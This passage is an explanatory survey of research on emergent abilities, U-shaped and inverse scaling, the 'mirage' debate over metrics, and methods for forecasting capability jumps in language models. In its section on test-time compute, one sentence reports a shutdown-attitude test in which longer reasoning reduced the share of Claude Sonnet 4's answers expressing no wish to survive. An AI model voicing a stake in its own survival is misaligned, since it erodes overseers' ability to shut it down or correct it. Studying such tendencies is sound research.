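GPT-4's results are a rough check on whether the labels help with prediction. McKenzie and colleagues obtained these results for five of the tasks, but did not have GPT-4's training compute. PaLM's labels would have predicted the wrong direction for Into the Unknown and Memo Trap. The first task was inverse in PaLM, but GPT-4 did well on it. The second was U-shaped in PaLM, but GPT-4 scored below every GPT-3 model.

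### What U-shapes do to the classification

The 2022 classification had no U-shaped category. Wei and colleagues listed three BIG-Bench tasks (TruthfulQA, Persian Idioms and Identify Math Theorems) under "not correlated with scale". The 2023 paper, again with Wei as first author, reprints the BIG-Bench curves for these tasks as earlier examples of U-shaped scaling.

Both labels can be defended. A U-shaped curve has no consistent upward or downward trend, so it meets the 2022 test for "not correlated", but performance does change with scale, falling and then rising. Moving the three tasks would reduce the "not correlated" category from 27 to 24, and nobody has published a new sorting of the rest. "Not correlated with scale" is best read as "no single direction", not as evidence that scale has no effect.

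TruthfulQA could already be placed in three categories, and "U-shaped" adds a fourth. The emergent label is based on Gopher, whose largest model scored more than 20% above chance while its smaller models stayed at chance. The benchmark's creators chose questions that GPT-3 models got wrong, which may partly explain why GPT-3 looks so poor on it. Combining a fall in one model family with a jump in another can produce a U shape without showing that any single family follows the whole curve.

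U-shapes may also lie underneath emergent curves. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models on MMLU and smaller sets of models on five BIG-Bench tasks, all with multiple-choice questions. They grouped the questions by difficulty. On hard questions, performance fell and then rose. On easy questions it rose, fell and rose again. An invented example shows how these patterns can add up to an emergent curve:

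| Questions | Smallest model | Second | Third | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40 | 50 | 45 | 70 |
| Hard | 20 | 10 | 15 | 40 |
| Average | 30 | 30 | 30 | 55 |

The average stays level for three models and then jumps, although both groups change throughout. On this account, the groups within an average can change a lot while the average itself stays level.

Wu and Lo scored each answer as −(p − 1)², where p is the correct option's share of the total probability the model assigned to the options. Scores range from −1 (worst) to 0 (best). Unlike accuracy, this score reflects small changes in confidence. The overall score rose smoothly on Persian question answering, but it still rose sharply on MMLU and arithmetic.

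Part of the contrast between easy and hard questions comes from the method. Wu and Lo defined difficulty by the average score of the models below the jump. If small models start out guessing, the questions they then get worse at will be classed as hard and those they improve on as easy, so the sorting favours a dip in the hard group's curve and a bump in the easy group's. It doesn't so easily explain why performance on easy questions falls again before the jump, which is the more informative finding.

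Their main example only partly supports the distractor hypothesis. On an MMLU question about which way heat "doesn't flow" according to the second law of thermodynamics, smaller models gave the correct option, "cold to hot without external energy", an average probability of 18%. They gave 29% to "hot to cold without external energy", which is consistent with the negation having no effect on their answers. But they also gave 29% to "cold to hot ever", which is nearly right and consistent with the negation having an effect.

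Wu and Lo also used the two patterns to predict the jump. They fitted separate curves to the easy and hard questions using only models below the threshold, averaged the two curves and converted the result into accuracy. On MMLU, arithmetic and Persian question answering, this method matched the later rise better than a standard S-shaped fit. However, they set the threshold where accuracy began to rise sharply, and they chose the form of each curve to suit the shapes they had seen. The test shows that smaller models' results contain useful information about the jump, but it isn't yet a forecast made in advance.

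### Inverse scaling in 2025 and 2026

*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, April 2026) seems to show inverse scaling on ordinary benchmarks. Hakim ran 31 models on 1,485 problems. Small models beat large ones on 115 problems, while large models did better on 715. When Hakim asked for brief answers to the 115 problems, large models' accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, and small models' accuracy fell by about 3 points. Hakim concluded that large models make mistakes because their answers are too long.

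The design is too weak to support this conclusion. Hakim picked the 115 problems because large models had done badly on them, then used the same scores to measure the gap. Some such problems would turn up by chance. Almost any change of prompt would then tend to raise the large models' scores and lower the small models' scores a little, which is what happened. A new set of models would have been a better test.

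Hakim also describes eleven models with at least 70 billion parameters, but the model list contains only four, all from the Llama family. Two of the four "large" models in the brevity experiment have fewer than 70 billion parameters. The brief prompts also asked for answers in a clearer format, and the scoring software marked an answer wrong if it could not find a clear choice. Some of the gain may therefore come from answers that were easier for the software to read. The result is compatible with the lesson from Redefine that prompts can change a scaling curve, but the figure of 7.7% of problems is not a usable estimate of how common inverse scaling is.

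There is better evidence of inverse scaling for a different kind of scale, the amount of reasoning a model writes before it answers. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. In one task, the model reads that you have an apple and an orange, along with irrelevant statements about probability, and must say how many fruits you have. Claude Opus 4 answered almost perfectly with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to around 85–90% with long reasoning. OpenAI's o3 was more stable.

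Gema and colleagues varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In one set-up they requested a particular amount. In the other they requested no particular amount, sampled five answers to each question and compared the shorter answers with the longer ones. The second comparison can't establish that length causes errors, because a model may write more when its reasoning has already gone wrong. DeepSeek R1's steepest fall in accuracy, from 70% to 30% with five distracting statements, appeared only in the second set-up. Claude Opus 4's accuracy declined in both, so the evidence for a causal effect is stronger for that model.

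The effect depends on the task and the model. With longer reasoning, accuracy stayed high on standard arithmetic benchmarks and declined little on the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks. In a test of attitudes to being shut down, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that expressed no wish to survive fell from 60% to 47% as its reasoning got longer, while o3's share rose from 72% to 76%.

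## Whether the emergent category comes from the choice of metric

Wei counts a third of the tasks as emergent. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the jumps in performance on such tasks mostly come from how researchers score answers, and that the models themselves improve smoothly. If they are right, whether a task is classed as emergent depends more on the scoring rule than on how models learn.

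### The argument

Suppose a model's loss per token on some task falls smoothly as the model grows. Schaeffer and colleagues illustrate this with a power law, in which a model with N parameters has loss (N/c)^α, where c is a positive constant and α is negative. The chance p of getting a token right is then exp(−loss), which rises smoothly towards 1.

Now suppose the right answer is L tokens long and the metric is exact match. If errors on different tokens are independent, the model gets the whole answer right with probability p^L. The expected number of wrong tokens is L × (1 − p). For a five-token answer:

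| Chance of getting each token right | Exact match | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.25 |

As per-token accuracy p rises, the expected number of wrong tokens falls linearly, while exact match starts near zero and then climbs steeply. Small test sets exaggerate the effect. At p = 0.3, exact match on a five-token answer is about 0.24%, so a model answering 100 questions would most likely score zero and appear to have no ability.

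Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the independence assumption is false. If errors cluster, so that a model tends to get a sum entirely right or entirely wrong, exact-match accuracy stays closer to p and the metric distorts the curve less.

The assumption that p rises smoothly matters more. Schaeffer and colleagues support it with scaling laws, but those describe average loss, which can fall smoothly even when loss on individual tasks does not. The argument therefore needs evidence from individual tasks.

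Multiple-choice questions need a different explanation, because the model only has to pick one option. Each answer is scored as right or wrong, so with two options, raising the probability of the correct one from 49% to 51% turns a wrong answer into a right one. Accuracy on the whole test jumps only if many questions cross this threshold at about the same scale.

### The tests

Schaeffer and colleagues had four models from the GPT-3 family multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. For answers with four or five digits, accuracy jumped as model size increased. They then rescored the same outputs with token edit distance, which counts the tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. Performance improved steadily on that metric.

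They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models scored above chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L implies. This is good evidence for the mirage argument on arithmetic, since the outputs stayed the same and only the scoring changed. But they tested no model between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, so their results don't show how smooth the curve is in that range.

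"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" used LaMDA for multiple-choice tasks because its outputs are public. LaMDA's jumps in accuracy disappeared under the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probability a model gives each option and the ideal value, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better.

This test is less convincing, because a model can improve its Brier score without learning anything about the task. Suppose a model guesses between two options with 99% confidence and is right half the time. Its average Brier score is 0.98. A larger model that gives each option 50% improves the score to 0.50, although it is still guessing.

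*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found something similar on MMLU and C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions. While accuracy was still at chance, the Brier score improved, but to no better than 0.75, the score for giving each of four options a probability of 25%. The smooth LaMDA curves may partly reflect the same drop in overconfidence.

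Schaeffer and colleagues also analysed all of BIG-Bench, using Wei's hand labels. They found emergent cases under only 4 of 39 metrics, and two of these, multiple-choice accuracy and exact match, accounted for over 92% of the cases. The 92% figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all tasks used those two metrics. If most tasks used them, most smooth tasks would too.

The remaining 8% of cases came from two other metrics, and Schaeffer and colleagues didn't rescore them. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) misreads this 8% as the share of breakthroughs that are still emergent after the criticism.

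"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also describes a last test, which created jumps on purpose in image models, for example by giving credit only when a model classified every image in a set correctly. This proves that a metric can create a jump, but not that one did so in the language models. The paper concludes that the emergent abilities reported so far are likely a mirage, though large language models may still have some.

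### The emergence score

The BIG-Bench team's measure of "breakthroughness", which Schaeffer and colleagues call the emergence score, offers a rule in place of judgement by eye. With y₁, y₂ and so on as the scores of successively larger models, it is:

emergence score = sign × (highest y − lowest y) / √(median of (yᵢ − yᵢ₋₁)²)

The emergence score is positive if the model with the best score is larger than the model with the worst, and negative otherwise. If six models, from smallest to largest, score 25, 26, 27, 28, 29 and 60, the range is 35 and the median step is 1, so the emergence score is 35. If the scores rise evenly from 25 to 60 instead, each step is 7 and the emergence score is 5.

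This rule doesn't account for chance level, and it uses model sizes only to order the scores, so a doubling in size counts the same as a thirteenfold increase. If most of the smaller models score exactly zero, the median step is zero and the formula doesn't work.

The emergence score also fails for families with only three models. The median of two squared steps is their mean, so a steady rise can score higher than a sudden jump. Scores of 25, 42.5 and 60 give 2, while scores of 25, 25 and 60 give 1.4. PaLM had three sizes, and 42 of Wei's 67 emergent tasks first emerged with PaLM.

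Schaeffer and colleagues treat a high score only as a hint of emergence, which is why they turned to the hand labels.

### What the 2022 paper had already found

Wei and colleagues had examined the choice of metric before the mirage paper appeared. They took six BIG-Bench tasks that are emergent for LaMDA and plotted cross-entropy loss next to the usual metrics. On all six, loss fell as models grew to 27 billion parameters, while accuracy and similar scores stayed near chance. The smaller models were therefore improving in a way that the usual metrics didn't show.

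However, the loss curves weren't entirely smooth. On the three tasks where the model writes its own answer, loss also began to fall faster at the scale of the jump. On the three multiple-choice tasks, loss improved for the wrong options as well as the right one, because larger models gave less extreme probabilities. As with the overconfident guesser, part of the improvement didn't reflect better knowledge of the answers. The losses for the right and wrong options separated only at the scale where accuracy rose substantially.

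Wei and colleagues also rescored three generative tasks with every metric that BIG-Bench provided, including BLEU and ROUGE, which give partial credit for overlapping words, but the jumps remained. Simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues partly answer this, because they show that a metric can give partial credit and still be far from linear. One version of ROUGE drops sharply when the error rate per token rises from 5% to 10%.

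### Wei's replies

Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, an undated post apparently from 2023, replied to the main objections.

Wei accepts that some emergent tasks look smooth under another metric, but argues that exact match is often what people care about. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but any partial credit for it would be arbitrary. This is a good defence of exact match as a measure of usefulness, but it doesn't show that anything sudden happens inside the model.

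Wei adds that smoothness on some tasks doesn't prove smoothness on all of them. On a task that involves converting phonetic symbols to ordinary spelling, even LaMDA's loss has a large kink.

Wei also concedes that a smooth substitute metric would be "very significant" if it could predict the jump in the metric people care about. At the time, Wei had seen no substantial evidence that one could do this for exact match or multiple-choice accuracy.

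A logarithmic axis for model size can make steady growth look sudden. If scores rose in direct proportion to size, models with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters might score 0.5, 5 and 50, which would look like a plateau and then a jump. Wei replotted GPT-3's curve on "modified arithmetic" with a linear axis, and the score still spiked between 7 and 13 billion parameters. Proportional growth would only about double the score over that step, so the axis doesn't explain this case. Wei also defends the log axis as a default because developers increase model size by multiples.

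With enough intermediate model sizes, any jump would presumably become a continuous rise, since one extra parameter can't take a model from 50% to 90%. Wei agrees, but replies that performance would still be flat up to some size, and that extrapolating from the flat part would not predict the rise.

Wei also acknowledges that almost any ability is emergent under this definition if the curve starts with a small enough model, since a model with one or two parameters scores at chance on practically everything. Wei credits Tal Linzen with the suggestion to specify a minimum size.

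Wei doubts that any change of metric would make a U-shaped curve, which falls and then shoots up, look smooth or predictable. Such a curve does rule out the simplest version of the mirage argument, because p^L can't fall if the per-token probability p only rises. But a dip in p could be gradual. On multiple-choice tasks, accuracy can even fall while the right option gains probability, if a wrong option gains more. U-shaped curves are therefore strong evidence against extrapolating from small models, but weaker evidence that the change is sudden.

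### Sharpness and predictability

The dispute often merges two questions: whether a curve is sharp, and whether anyone can forecast it from smaller models. All four combinations are possible:

| | Gradual | Sharp |
|---|---|---|
| **Forecast possible** | GPT-4's overall loss | Exact match on a long answer, if p follows a known curve |
| **Forecast difficult** | MMLU accuracy, when every model so far is at chance | The phonetic task, where loss has a kink |

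Schaeffer and colleagues mainly test whether the jumps are sharp, while Wei mainly defends the claim that they are unpredictable. Both sides can be right about the same task. A jump in exact match matters to someone who needs correct sums, even if p rises smoothly. In that case, measuring p in small models might reveal when the jump will come.

Wei's emergent category requires performance to rise from chance to well above it, but the rise doesn't strictly have to be sharp. Whether a task fits the category depends on the metric, so the label applies to a task and its scoring method together. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergence as contested.

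### How far prediction has come

Du and colleagues replaced model size with training loss on the horizontal axis. They trained more than 30 models, with up to 32 billion parameters, on the same mix of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 tasks. Models with equal loss performed about equally well, whatever their size.

Eight tasks improved from the start even though they were scored by accuracy or exact match, so these metrics don't always produce a plateau. The other four were MMLU, C-Eval and two versions of a set of maths word problems, each in a different language. Performance on these stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed gradually. On MMLU and C-Eval, the threshold remained when Du and colleagues used a continuous metric, the probability of the correct answer.

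A known threshold makes a forecast possible. With a fixed amount of training text, Du and colleagues write the loss of a model with N parameters as L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where L∞ is the loss that no increase in size can remove, and N₀ and α are constants (α is positive here). If an ability appears at loss η, it should appear once

N ≥ N₀ · (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

Finding η is difficult because it comes from models that have already crossed it. The smaller models in the study, trained on up to 500 billion tokens, stayed near chance on all four tasks. The η value of 2.2 applies only to that training text and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens).

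*Small-Scale Experiments* relies on the same link between loss and ability. The link helps researchers judge whether a new design is better overall, even when they can't predict which abilities a model will have at a given loss.

Accuracy on multiple-choice tests is particularly hard to forecast. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced the difficulty to the probabilities that models give the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the right one of four options a probability of 0.4. It answers correctly if it spreads the other 0.6 evenly over the wrong options, but incorrectly if it puts all 0.6 on one of them. A forecast of accuracy therefore has to predict the probability of each wrong option too.

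"Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?" measured how closely scores on individual questions followed training compute. On the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, a set of science questions, the correlation exceeded 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the score was the log probability of the right answer. When the score was that answer's probability divided by the total for all the options, the share fell to 40%. It was lower still for accuracy, and using the Brier score, which is continuous, did not restore it. This qualifies the 2023 mirage paper, which has the same first and last authors, because it shows that a continuous metric can remove a jump without making performance predictable.

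*Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022), an earlier analysis of BIG-Bench, fits this explanation. It reports that on six tasks with sudden improvements, the gap between right and wrong options began to widen at the same point as performance began to rise sharply.

Chance in training can also affect whether a curve looks smooth or emergent. Zhao and colleagues trained small models on addition, using 200 random seeds for each size. A seed fixes a model's random starting values and the order of its training data. They trained the models on sums of up to 35 digits and tested them on sums of 40 digits. At many sizes, the models split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed. The share of successes rose gradually with size, but a curve drawn from one model per size could jump where it moved from the failing group to the successful one, while other seeds gave a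 smooth curve.

The split also appeared under a continuous metric based on loss, so exact match didn't create it. Zhao and colleagues found a similar split on MMLU when they reset the last layers of a half-billion-parameter model and trained it further, repeating this 80 times. Many of the failures there came from not answering in the multiple-choice format, so they are weak evidence of what the model didn't know. Still, scaling studies usually plot one training run per model size, so some of Wei's labels might change if someone trained the same models again with different seeds.

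*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) suggests that some jumps during training reflect real changes inside the model. The study covered models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using ten seeds per size. Abilities such as continuing a repeated sequence appeared abruptly and at different times for different seeds, though earlier on average in larger models.

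Baherwani and colleagues then took a copy of a model saved just before the jump and replaced its attention patterns, which determine which earlier words it draws on, with those from just after the jump. This recovered most of the improvement. The choice of metric can't explain that result, but the tasks were single prompts, far simpler than most of BIG-Bench.

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) used a related idea to predict such a jump. In tiny models, an attention pattern that comes before the ability gave a median warning of 975 training steps, about 15% of the run. The method works only when researchers already know which internal change to look for.

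Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest forecasting test in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*. They trained a neural network to predict a language model's accuracy on 66 tasks for the rest of its training run, based on the first 20%. The network's average error was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for a standard S-shaped formula, even though the formula was given the model's true future loss.

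The network's inputs are early accuracy scores and the probabilities the model gives to individual words in ordinary text. Those probabilities are the kind of smooth substitute metric Wei had in mind. Including them reduces the average error only slightly on MMLU, from 2.11 points to 2.02, but on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, it reduces the error from 0.92 to 0.51.

The average error can also be this small even if the network misses a jump on a few tasks. The network needs data from the start of the run it is forecasting, so developers can't yet use it before training begins to predict what a larger model will be able to do.
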